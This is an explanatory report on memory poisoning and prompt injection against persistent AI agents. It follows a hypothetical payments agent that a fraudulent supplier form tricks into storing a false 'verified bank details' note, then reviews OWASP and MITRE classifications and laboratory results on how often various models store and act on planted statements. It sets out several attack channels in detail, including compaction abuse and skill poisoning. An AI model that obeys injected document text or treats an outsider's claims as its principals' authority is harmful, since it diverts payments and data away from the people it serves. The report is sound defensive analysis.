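# The security of AI agents that keep memory and run business processes

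## Persistent agents and how they remember

An accounts-payable department checks the invoices that suppliers send to a company and arranges the payments. Most of the work is routine, such as comparing invoices with purchase orders, chasing missing references and entering payments. Suppose a company gives this routine work to an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails, keeps notes on each supplier and prepares payments every working day for months. The notes it makes about a supplier in March affect how it treats that supplier's invoice in June.

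An agent in this sense is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads the text it has, chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out (such as a ledger search or a reply to a supplier), reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or something stops it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the loop that includes memory, in which the agent observes its surroundings, may fetch something from memory, acts, receives feedback and may update the memory. The whole sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

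A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, supplies the instructions, connects the tools, holds the permissions and passes each result back to the model. When the model outputs a request to prepare a payment, the harness calls the payment system. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in products with different harnesses.

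The harness also controls what text the model receives. A model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. For the payments agent, that window has to hold the instructions, the day's emails, the tool results and the agent's own earlier steps. One continuous run is called a session, and the harness clears the context window when the session ends. Processing invoices doesn't change the model itself, so without long-term memory the agent would start each morning with no information about any supplier. Long-term memory is text or records that outlast the session and that the harness can put back into the context window later. An agent that carries information across sessions in this way is called a persistent agent.

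The distinction between short-term and long-term memory is often unclear. Hu and colleagues point out that both can be stored in the same place and differ in when the agent writes and reads them. An agent may use a notes file as scratch paper one morning and as long-term memory the next day.

### What the memory holds

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory into factual, experience and procedural memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as that a supplier called Northfield Paper invoices in euros and allows thirty days for payment. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes. For example, the agent might record that it asked the warehouse manager for the order number missing from a Northfield invoice in March, and that she supplied it the same day. Procedural memory holds steps the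 agent can load and follow for a matching task, such as how to compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note before preparing a payment.

Psychologists made much the same distinctions decades ago. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) cites Tulving (1972) for the difference between episodic memory, which keeps particular events, and semantic memory, which keeps general knowledge. It cites Squire (1992) for procedural memory, which supports skills. Engineers use the labels rather loosely. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) lists six types, including one for the emotional tone of past conversations.

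*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) describes how Altrina, an agent that works in a web browser, stores its experiences. Each entry records the state of the browser beforehand, the agent's internal state (including its overall goal), the action it took, and the state of the browser afterwards. For the payments agent, an entry might contain a supplier record with an empty tax field, the goal of clearing the invoice, a lookup in the tax register, and the completed record. Altrina's software retrieves entries by comparing the present situation with those stored. The paper calls this procedural learning although each entry records a single event, so the categories overlap.

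Agents increasingly store procedures as skills, which they reuse for later tasks of the same kind. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes skills as files that people can read, version and share between agents and models. A finance team could open an invoice-matching skill and correct a step, which is hard to do with behavior trained into a model's parameters. The team could also copy the skill to the agent that handles travel expenses, but any mistakes in it would be copied too.

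Dash and colleagues think a bad entry has more impact in procedural memory than in factual memory, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does while a fact only informs its reasoning. That seems right when an entry is clearly one or the other, but many are not. For example, "Northfield expects payment on Fridays" is worded as a fact but has the effect of an instruction. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an October 2026 guide for people who build business agents, treats all persistent memory as both data and a layer of configuration that influences behaviour. This is the safer assumption for an agent that prepares payments.

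### How something gets written

A little notation makes the dependence on memory exact. Call the store M, the write function W and the retrieval function R. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the input to a session, U, into the user's request q and any material d that comes with it, such as a document or a web page. After the session the store is

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

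that is, the old store plus whatever the write function took from the input. In a later session with a new input U′, the language model G produces the answer

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The last line does not contain d, the material from the first session. If d was Northfield's March email, it can affect the June answer only through what W wrote to the store and R later retrieved. The email has no effect if W stored nothing from it, but if W stored a sentence, the June session may depend on the email even though nobody has it open any more.

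The union sign is a simplification, because real stores also change and lose entries. Hu and colleagues split updating memory into formation, which picks candidate memories out of what has just happened, and evolution, which merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. When Northfield changes its delivery address, formation determines whether the agent records the new address, and evolution determines what happens to the old one.

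Products differ in which component writes to memory. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the main model in assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini does so itself by calling a memory tool. In other systems, a separate memory manager monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Mem0, a widely cited example, does this asynchronously, so the main model may finish its reply before the manager stores anything.

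Dash and colleagues also ask what sets off a write and who settles its content, and they find four channels:

- **An explicit instruction.** Someone asks the agent to remember that Northfield has moved, and the agent stores what the instruction specifies.
- **A standing policy.** The system prompt, which is the fixed set of instructions that the harness supplies, asks the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The model then judges each incoming email against that wording.
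- **Experience turned into procedure.** After an unfamiliar job, a correction from a user or a recovery from an error, the agent judges that its steps are worth repeating and writes them up as a skill.
- **Compaction.** The software condenses the history of the session when the context window fills up or the session ends.

Long-running agents can hardly do without compaction. After some hundreds of emails, the payments agent fills its context window. The harness then has a model summarise the earlier part of the session and replaces the original text with the summary. In the channel that Dash and colleagues describe, the summary also goes into long-term memory. Nobody selects its content item by item. The model follows a general prompt to summarise and keeps what it judges important. A summary may keep the fact that invoice 4471 is on hold but drop the reason for the hold or the name of the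 person who ordered it. It can also drop a manager's instruction.

In three of the four channels, the model's own judgement largely determines what the agent remembers over time. Microsoft's guide proposes moving that decision to a policy layer outside the model. The agent may nominate a fact, but the policy layer considers its provenance (where it came from and who caused the agent to store it), its sensitivity and how long to keep it. If the fact passes, a memory service stores it with an expiry time; otherwise, it lasts only for the session. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) proposes another check, in which the component that curates memory after a task can use read-only tools to compare a claim with the live business system, or re-enact a procedure, before writing to memory.

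Both are proposals for how to build such systems. Dash and colleagues report that current agents typically have no validation step between the model's decision to write and the memory store.

### How memory comes back

A stored note has no effect until R returns it to the context window. Pulipaka and colleagues test three designs for R, and one invoice can show how they differ. Northfield's invoice is due on 30 June. The store holds several thousand notes, including one on Northfield's payment terms and another recording that the treasury department releases no payments in the last two days of a quarter.

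The simplest design loads every stored item into the context window at every session, which is how Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT's memory. Both notes are certain to be there, but so are thousands of other items, which take up room that the day's emails need. The model then has to pick out the two notes that matter. This design works for an assistant with fifty facts about one user, but it works poorly for a supplier database.

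Searching by similarity, as Mem0 does, scales better. An embedding function turns each note into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software does the same to the new request and computes the cosine of the angle between the request's vector a and each note's vector b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It then returns the K notes with the highest values. The note on Northfield's terms will score well against an email from Northfield. The note on the treasury's quarter-end rule mentions neither Northfield nor an invoice, so it may easily be left out, although it is the one that should stop the payment. Some systems add other criteria to reduce this risk. Generative Agents, a 2023 research system that *Grounding Agent Memory* cites among the early designs, ranked memories by recency and importance as well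 as relevance.

In the remaining design, a second model reads the request and the stored notes, then selects which notes to pass along. That model could infer that 30 June ends a quarter and include the treasury note. Pulipaka and colleagues use this design for their main retrieval results because they consider it closer to the capable memory selection in deployed assistants. It requires another model call each time, and the second model can select the wrong notes. The company will not see that model's decision unless the harness logs it.

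Hu and colleagues note that some systems retrieve from the memory store only once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve again as the work proceeds. If an agent retrieves only once, at six in the morning, for a task that lasts all day, it will miss a correction that a colleague makes to the store at nine.

### Responsibility for a process

A chatbot that remembers its user's favourite restaurants is a persistent agent. The payments agent is also responsible for a business process, which changes its position in several practical ways.

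A persistent agent has standing credentials, meaning keys, tokens or accounts that it keeps between tasks. A chat assistant might use an employee's login for the length of a conversation, whereas the payments agent has its own access to the mailbox and the ledger at all hours.

The agent also starts work without being asked. A timer or an incoming email opens the session, so the new input U′ consists of the harness's fixed instructions and whatever the suppliers sent overnight. No employee is there to say what the company wants that day, so the agent has to work this out from its instructions and from R(U′, M′). The longer it has done the job, the more of this information will be in memory.

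The agent may also have the authority to act with nobody present. A company may let it release payments below some limit, or only prepare them for approval. Approval helps less if the approver sees forty payments at noon, each with an amount and an account number, but cannot see the note from March that influenced one of them.

Finally, the bank file, the cash forecast and perhaps other agents rely on the payments agent's output being correct, so a mistaken note can spread into records that have no link back to it.

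Microsoft's guide gives an example of how this can go wrong without malice. An engineering lead tells an agent that a project called Atlas targets 15 December, and the agent stores the date. Atlas is later moved to 18 November in the system of record, the database the company treats as authoritative for such dates. A week after the change, the agent still answers "December 15", in the format the lead prefers. Microsoft's remedy is for the agent to remember the format preference but look up the date each time, through the one component with permission to read that database. Microsoft writes that "memory is useful context, not automatic authority." Removing the stale date also takes some care, because copies can survive in summaries, caches and search indexes after the software deletes the original record.

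### How long agents can work, and how much firms use them

The usual measure of an agent's ability to complete long tasks is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, tracks time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

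Agents do worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long inside Google and, after an adjustment of his own, sixteen minutes long inside OpenAI. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) explains that one reason for the gap is that test tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people. Accounts payable work has those dependencies too, and a finance director would presumably want a success rate far above 80%.

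These figures don't limit how long an agent can stay in service. The payments agent may take ten minutes to process each invoice, but a scheduler can restart it every morning for a year, with memory carried from one session to the next.

At least one large AI company already uses agents heavily. OpenAI values its median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. These researchers build the technology, so the figure is a poor guide to how much finance departments elsewhere use agents.

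### Prompt injection

The payments agent reads text from outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection. This is text in a document, page, email or tool result that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, an invoice might include an instruction for any AI system that reads it to change the supplier's bank details. A clerk would see this as an odd sentence in a supplier's document. But as Dash and colleagues explain, a language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's document as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, with no structural mark separating instructions from data. It may therefore treat the line as if the company had written it. An agent without long-term memory loses the injected text when the session ends, though any payment it caused remains. A persistent agent may also write the false instruction into its store, which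 researchers call memory poisoning, and R can then return it in sessions that don't include the invoice.

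## Why retained context widens the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence it. For a payments agent without long-term memory, those points are the emails, documents and tool results in the current session. Memory adds whatever the agent read and stored in earlier sessions. Microsoft, in an account of how it protects memory in Microsoft 365, writes that an attack on a system without memory has to succeed within a single prompt, whereas memory lets the attacker prepare it in stages. Defences are often lower by the time the planted content takes effect, and the attack is harder to investigate because the original context is gone.

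Dash and colleagues analyse how such content gets into memory. They assume a fairly weak attacker, who cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as an employee or see the agent's reasoning, and who does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker can only place text where the agent will read it. In accounts payable, anyone who can email an invoice can do that. For the attack to succeed, the agent must then write to memory, the entry must contain what the attacker wanted, and the agent must retrieve that entry in a later session and act on it.

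### Four channels and nine weaknesses

Each of the four write channels (an explicit instruction, a standing policy, compaction, and experience turned into a skill) is useful, and an agent without any of them would learn nothing. Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine weaknesses in the model, the prompts and the surrounding system.

| Level | Weakness | Channels it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably tell instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
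| Model | Loses track of which source made a statement | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | Gives vague rules about what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | Asks for summaries without separating trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Has no check between the decision to write and the store | All except skills |
| System | Puts every source into one context window | All except skills |
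| System | Lets outside text influence when compaction happens | Compaction |
| System | Does not inspect new skills | Skills |
| System | Revises skills automatically, building on any bad step | Skills |

**Explicit instruction** is the simplest channel to attack. A supplier's document contains a sentence asking the agent to remember something. The agent treats it as a company request and obeys without judging whether the content is sensible. In a variant, the document makes the request conditional on an ordinary reply from the user. The agent asks a clerk a routine question about the document, the clerk agrees, and the agent stores the attacker's content as if the clerk had approved it. This variant has fewer chances to work on a payments agent that runs unattended than on an assistant that talks to staff all day.

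An attack on the **standing policy** needs no request. A false statement about how Northfield Paper handles payments will pass as relevant because it is about a supplier and looks useful. Dash and colleagues give OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as an example of a system with a loosely worded policy. The attacker can also supply a false precedent, an invented record of a past job in the format the agent uses for its own experience. The payments agent might read an account of an earlier change of bank details that went through without a phone call, store it as a success, and skip the call next time. Dash and colleagues call these weak-signal attacks because the text contains no command or odd phrase for a filter to detect.

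An attacker exploits **compaction** through repetition. A long supplier pack might make the same false claim in several sections, worded differently each time so that no single sentence stands out. The model that writes the summary tends to treat repeated points as important. The pack's length also helps fill the context window, which can trigger compaction while the claim is still there. The summary may then record the claim in one line, with no source.

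The **skill** channel takes longer to exploit, and the effect can grow. Suppose the agent sets up a new supplier for the first time, and a document in the file includes a step that sends it to a web address the attacker controls. The job finishes without an error, and the agent saves the steps, including that one, as a skill it applies to every new supplier afterwards. An agent that refines its own skills treats each error-free run as confirmation, and later steps may come to depend on the bad one. This channel exists only where the agent writes its own skills, so a finance team can avoid it by writing and approving them by hand.

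The number nine shouldn't carry much weight, because some of the weaknesses are related. Dash and colleagues describe the missing inspection of skills as structurally equivalent to the missing check on other writes, and two of the compaction weaknesses work together. A company could address several weaknesses with one change, such as a check that every write has to pass. The analysis explains why each route should work, but tests are needed to measure how often it does.

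### A payment that relies on an old note

Suppose the company has a rule that before any money goes to a supplier's new bank account, someone in accounts payable phones the supplier on a number already on file.

In March, a fraudster who has got into a Northfield mailbox sends an updated supplier form with a new account number and a claim that accounts payable has already confirmed the change by phone. The company owes Northfield nothing that day, so the agent files the form without making a payment. Because its system prompt includes an instruction to save useful facts about suppliers, the agent also stores a note that Northfield has new bank details and that the company has verified them.

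The claim has now gained trust because the memory store holds it as one of the company's own notes, with no sender attached. A careful reader of the original form could have seen that it was a supplier's statement about what the company had done, and asked accounts payable whether it was true.

The fraudster doesn't need to do anything for the next six weeks. A filter on incoming mail could only have caught the form when it arrived in March, and it contained no request for money. A clerk who glanced at the form has seen hundreds of others since and may not remember it.

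At the end of April, an invoice arrives from the same mailbox with the new account number. An agent without memory would find an unfamiliar account and no record of a phone call, so it would have to stop under the rule. The invoice could state that the call had taken place, but then the claim and the payment request would be in the same document, from the same sender. The agent with memory searches for Northfield, finds its note and treats the rule as satisfied. *Authority* changes at this step, because the supplier has no authority to certify the company's own checks, yet the agent, which is authorized to prepare payments, now uses its standing credentials on the supplier's word.

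The note affects more than that invoice. The approver sees a plausible amount and an account number that the agent describes as verified. Once the payment goes through, the agent updates the supplier record, and payments for Northfield's genuine invoices in May and June may also go to the fraudster's account. Deleting the note then would not restore the old account number in the ledger.

The attack could fail because the agent didn't save the claim, the search missed it, or the model asked for a phone call anyway. A payment system that blocks payments to a changed account until a named employee records the call would stop the fraud whatever the memory contained. Without that control, a log linking the note to the March form would at least expose the fraud afterwards.

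### How much exposure memory adds

An illustrative sum shows how the quantities combine. An agent reads 50,000 documents a year, and one in 10,000 is hostile, which makes five on average. Take the write rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker's content ends up in memory) as 34.25%. The expected number of poisoned entries in a year is

50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.3425 ≈ 1.7

and the chance of at least one is

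1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.3425)^50,000 ≈ 82%.

Suppose that each entry lasts 125 days, that four tasks a day match it, and that it changes what the agent does in 17.4% of them. Over the life of the year's entries, the expected number of affected tasks is

1.7125 × 125 × 4 × 0.174 ≈ 149.

If an agent handled each document in a separate session and kept nothing, five hostile documents could affect at most five tasks, even if every attack worked.

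The document volume, the share of hostile documents, the 125 days and the four matching tasks are invented for the example. Dash and colleagues measured the two percentages on OpenClaw with a single model, averaging across several types of attack. The second percentage covers retrieval and use together. Both percentages come from a benchmark of constructed attacks, so a real accounts department could see quite different rates.

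The 82% figure also depends on documents being hostile, and attacks succeeding, independently of one another. If exactly five documents were hostile, it would be 88%. But fraudsters reuse templates, and if one copy fails, the others probably will too. That would lower the chance of any poisoned entry while leaving the average at 1.7.

The type of attack makes a bigger difference. Northfield's false note is worded as a plain fact, and for attacks of that type the OpenClaw rates were only 8.33% and 5.93%. With those rates, the same calculation gives an expected 0.4 entries, a 34% chance of at least one, and about 12 affected tasks. That is far fewer than 149, but still more than the maximum of five for the agent without memory.

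It is possible to work out when memory starts to exceed that ceiling. If w is the write rate, u the share of matching tasks that a stored entry affects, and n the number of matching tasks during the entry's life, then each hostile document affects w × u × n tasks on average. Without memory it affects at most one. The two are equal when

n = 1 / (w × u),

which is about 17 tasks at the average rates and about 202 at the rates for plain facts. At four matching tasks a day, an entry would need to last a little over four days in the first case and about seven weeks in the second. Expiry dates therefore help in direct proportion. If notes lasted 30 days instead of 125, the 12 affected tasks would fall to about 3.

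Counting tasks does treat them all alike, and one diverted payment may cost the company more than a hundred slightly wrong replies to suppliers.

### Memory that several agents share

Dash and colleagues leave out stores that several users share. A finance department has good reasons to share one, since its travel-expense agent and its supplier chatbot may both need to know Northfield's terms. If three agents read the same store, and each meets four matching tasks a day and uses the entry at the same rate, the number of affected tasks rises from 149 to 447.

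In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler warns that a poisoned item might pass from one user's conversation to another's, or to a subagent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job). He argues that when agents share memory, they transfer trust along with the data. He uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted material with trusted material until the two are hard to separate.

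The Northfield note could spread this way without any further attack. The payments agent might mention the verified account in its weekly summary, and the expenses agent might read the summary and save the point as its own note. The store would then contain two entries that agree, with the second naming the payments agent as its source. Software that resolves conflicts between memories could treat the agreement as confirmation. Habler's warning is an expert judgement from an interview, and he gives no measurements of how often such spread occurs, but it requires only that one agent reads what another wrote.

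Agents can share more than a memory store. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel with several participants. A malicious message from one participant can influence how the agent later treats the others. ATLAS also lists changes to an agent's configuration files, which outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the files. An attacker who changed the configuration could switch off the requirement for human approval, which would be worse than a false note about one supplier but would normally require more access than sending an email.

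### Secrets in the store

Memory also gives attackers more to steal. Over several months, the payments agent may record suppliers' discounts, the names of approvers, the limit below which it can pay without approval, and perhaps a portal password that someone once pasted into an email. A successful prompt injection could then expose months of notes, in addition to the current context window and whatever the agent's tools can reach.

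According to MITRE, attackers usually extract information by getting the agent to include it in an action that looks legitimate, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. MITRE's catalogue has separate entries for credentials in internal documents that software adds to the collection an agent searches, and for keys and tokens in the agent's own configuration files. MITRE notes that people often keep these keys and tokens in less protected places for convenience, even though secure storage exists. A stolen key is particularly serious because it lets the attacker use the payment system directly, without having to manipulate the agent.

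A poisoned memory entry can also cause an ongoing leak. In a hypothetical case that Microsoft simplified from patterns in security research, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions. The assistant processes it and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, the assistant stores content the attacker chose, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. A similar entry in an accounts payable agent's memory might cause it to copy each payment notice to an extra address. Microsoft adds that memory updates usually happen asynchronously from the conversation, which makes ordinary human approval harder.

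### How OWASP and MITRE classify these attacks

Two public classifications give security teams common names for these risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) was released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory & Context Poisoning, which it describes as poisoning that changes behaviour long after the initial interaction. Goal hijacking, abuse of identity and privilege, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures have separate entries.

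The Northfield fraud fits ASI06 when the agent stores the note. When the approver accepts the agent's assurance that the account is verified, the fraud also fits ASI09, which covers people approving harmful actions because an agent's explanation is convincing. If the false account number spreads through the ledger and the forecast, ASI08 (cascading failures) applies as well. A company that assigned each entry to a different team could easily find that no team was responsible for the whole fraud.

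In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry explains that it addresses corrupted context that stays available and that the system continues to trust, rather than a model's one-time exposure to malicious content. The article extends this concern to hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points, and to local configuration files. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the entry as covering searchable document stores and context windows as well as memory, so its scope is broader than long-term memory.

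ATLAS is organised by attackers' techniques, so each step of an attack can have its own label. The March form matches MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers placing malicious content where an agent's tool will retrieve it. The write then falls under *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), which has two subdivisions. Memory covers changes that carry over to future sessions, and Thread covers instructions that remain active for the rest of a conversation, which may run over several sessions. The payments agent could suffer both if the harness kept one long thread for each supplier.

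ATLAS also grades how far each technique has got in practice. MITRE rates context poisoning as "demonstrated" and the theft of data through an agent's tools as "realized", the higher grade. Neither ATLAS nor OWASP's agentic list estimates how often memory attacks happen. OWASP (2026) also keeps a separate list for language-model applications, and the edition published in August maps its risks to both ATLAS and the agentic list.

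### Is this only prompt injection?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still call it prompt injection with a delay. The classifications partly support this objection. According to MITRE's *Memory* entry, attackers inject memories through direct or indirect prompt injection, either by addressing the model themselves or by planting text in something it reads. Microsoft (2026) assigned the codes for both prompt injection and context poisoning to one practice, in which companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember those companies favourably. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, 2026) likewise treats persistent memory as changing the threat model for prompt injection. The sceptic would say that memory would need no special protection if models stopped obeying instructions in documents.

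Dash and colleagues disagree and call prompt injection and memory poisoning fundamentally different, partly because prompt injection needs the hostile text in the context window each time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. That seems right, and the exposure sum depends on this difference. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly describe planted memories that lie dormant and re-emerge across several later conversations.

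Their other reason is that a poisoned document may contain no instructions, and so may look legitimate. The injection detectors they tested did catch fewer attacks of this kind. But the contrast is less clear than they suggest, because half of their six attack types carry recognisable signs, and an agent without memory can also believe a false statement in a document. With memory, the agent also meets the statement again later, without the document it came from.

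Even if the company installed a perfect fix for prompt injection on 1 April, and the model never again followed an instruction from a supplier, the March note about Northfield would still be in the store. The note contains no instruction, so the fix wouldn't affect it, and the agent would still rely on it at the end of April. Someone would have to find the note and delete it, along with any copies in summaries or in other agents' notes. So prompt injection and memory poisoning often enter the same way, but memory poisoning also requires controls on what the agent stores and a way to clean up afterwards.

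The maintainers of OpenClaw reportedly hold that attacks of this kind cross no authorisation boundary. The argument has some force, because the attack uses only the permissions the owner gave the agent to read the mail and write to its own memory. Nobody breaks into an account or gets past an access check. The argument fits the agent's part in the Northfield fraud, where every write and payment was within its permissions.

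Permissions determine what the agent may do, but not whose word it may act on. The company allowed the agent to record what suppliers tell it, but did not allow suppliers to certify the company's phone checks. Security engineers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider induces a program to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Microsoft makes the same distinction. Its guide for builders asks for a record of provenance, and Microsoft also wants each memory entry to reflect the user's legitimate intent. It does not regard prompting alone as a reliable security boundary.

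If the maintainers are right that no permission check is faulty, they may have no bug to fix, and a company that uses such an agent has to decide for itself which facts the agent may accept from a supplier's document. Gadgil adds that protecting memory updates should not stop the agent from adapting usefully. The payments agent could keep learning Northfield's invoice format and delivery habits from Northfield's own emails. It would store a change of bank details only as an unverified claim, and the payment system would wait for an employee to record the phone call.

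## Laboratory tests of planting a false memory

The two percentages in the exposure sum came from a laboratory test. In such tests, researchers plant false entries in an agent's memory and count how often the agent later acts on them. The results depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker do, and in the earliest papers the attacker could do a lot.

### What the attacker can reach

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on agents that look up stored examples or documents before they act. The attacker puts hostile entries in the store and then searches for a trigger, a short run of words that moves the vector of any request containing it into a small region of the embedding space. The hostile entries lie in the same region, so similarity search returns them. The attack did better than four comparison methods on three agents and required no model training. But as Dash and colleagues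 point out, it requires direct access to the memory, and the trigger has to appear in a later request. A fraudster who could write to the payments agent's store would already be inside one of the company's systems, and would probably have easier ways to divert a payment.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access to the memory. The attacker only sends queries, as any user could, and the agent itself writes the hostile content to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues class this as an attack over several turns, so the attacker needs an account and time to converse with the agent. To harm anyone else, the attacker also needs a victim whose sessions use the same memory store. A chatbot that keeps one memory for all its customers might meet that condition, but the payments agent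 doesn't, because suppliers send it documents and have no user account.

Later researchers dropped both assumptions because few real attackers could satisfy them. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who edit the memory or pose as users. Pulipaka and colleagues allow the attacker a single document and no further contact with the agent. A newer benchmark, *MemoryDojo* (2026), has a similar restriction. It runs tasks in sequence and changes what the agent observes in one session, but not the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or later tool results.

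### Three rates and how they combine

An attack through a document can fail at three points. The agent may not store the false statement, a later session may not retrieve it, or the model may read it and carry on as before. Pulipaka and colleagues measure each separately. For attempt i, let wᵢ be 1 if the agent stored the attacker's statement and 0 if it did not. Let rᵢ be 1 if a later session retrieved the entry, and uᵢ be 1 if the agent then did what the attacker wanted. Over N attempts, the end-to-end rate is

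(1/N) Σ wᵢ rᵢ uᵢ.

Suppose an agent stores 50 of 100 false statements, later retrieves 40 of those 50, and acts on 20 of those 40. The write rate is 50%, the retrieval rate is 80%, and the use rate is 50%. Multiplying these gives the end-to-end rate of 20% only because each rate is a percentage of the statements that passed the previous step.

The main results of Pulipaka and colleagues don't have that property because Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the false statements meant to direct an agent's actions, too few to estimate what happens after storage. They instead tested retrieval and use on a standard set of 400 entries. To get realistic wording, they directly asked each model to save the attacker's statement and kept its paraphrase. Where a model refused, they used a paraphrase from a model that had agreed. Claude saved only 56.5% of the action-directing statements even when asked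 directly, so its later tests include many entries that it had declined to store.

### Getting the entry written

The writing test uses 700 pairs, each with a document and a false statement. The documents come from 15 sources, including news articles, court rulings, company filings, code and emails. In each trial, a user asks an ordinary question about a document in which the researchers have embedded the attack. In 500 pairs, the statement attributes something false to the user, such as a favourite brand, a political opinion or an illness. Pulipaka and colleagues call these behaviour goals. The other 200 pairs have agent-action goals, which would change how an agent does a job, for example by sending copies of finished files to an outside address. An attempt counts as a success only if the stored entry keeps the attacker's meaning.

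The researchers ran the test with both a memory tool that the main model calls and a separate memory manager. The table shows the results for agent-action goals. The use rate and end-to-end rate cover later tasks related to the planted entry.

| Model | Write rate, memory tool | Write rate, separate manager | Use rate once retrieved | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% | 63.0% |
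| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% | not reported |

With a memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the agent-action statements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The gap was much smaller for behaviour goals, at 99.8% and 64.2%. Claude was evidently far less likely to store an instruction about what to do than a claim about the user. The false note about Northfield is worded as a statement of fact, so a company that relied on the 6.5% figure might underestimate the risk of such a note being stored.

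The models also differ in how they resist attacks. When an agent-action attack produced no memory, Claude openly rejected the request in 61.2% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 2.0%, and almost always just answered the user's question. An open rejection alerts the user that the document is hostile, but when a payments agent runs unattended, someone sees that warning only if the harness forwards it.

The separate manager reads only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document, so the false statement has to get into the answer before the manager can store it. This step lowers most of the write rates, but by how much depends on the manager model. In a side test, Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five small models. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's statement in 24.3% of them and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The figures in the table come from Gemini 3.1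 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a company with a stricter manager could expect lower rates.

These results also come from an optimised attack. For about 200 rounds, one model proposed wording, a practice model read the poisoned documents, and a critic model explained the failures. Older Claude models then helped narrow 30 candidates to one, which the researchers used for every document and statement. They developed the attack on material separate from the test set, so it was not tuned to the test documents. It worked about as well when the surrounding document was in one of 20 other languages.

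The benefit of optimising the attack depended on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that other researchers had developed earlier. On behaviour goals with a memory tool, the simpler attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 3.0% of trials, compared with 99.4% for the optimised attack. But it succeeded in 62.4% of trials against Gemini, 62.8% against Kimi and 79.0% against DeepSeek, so an attacker who skips the optimisation is a realistic concern for those three models.

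Wording accounts for much of the difference. In 1,800 further trials, a direct request to save something succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, while a more casual mention of the same content succeeded 2.5% of the time. Changing the text that framed the request had almost no effect.

### The harness changes the result

Each model ran in an imitation of its own maker's product, so GPT-5.5 may look far more gullible than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at least partly because of the harness. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in each other's harnesses. These are the write rates for agent-action goals, with 50 trials in each cell.

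| Model | GPT-style harness | Claude-style harness | Gemini-style harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 24% | 74% |

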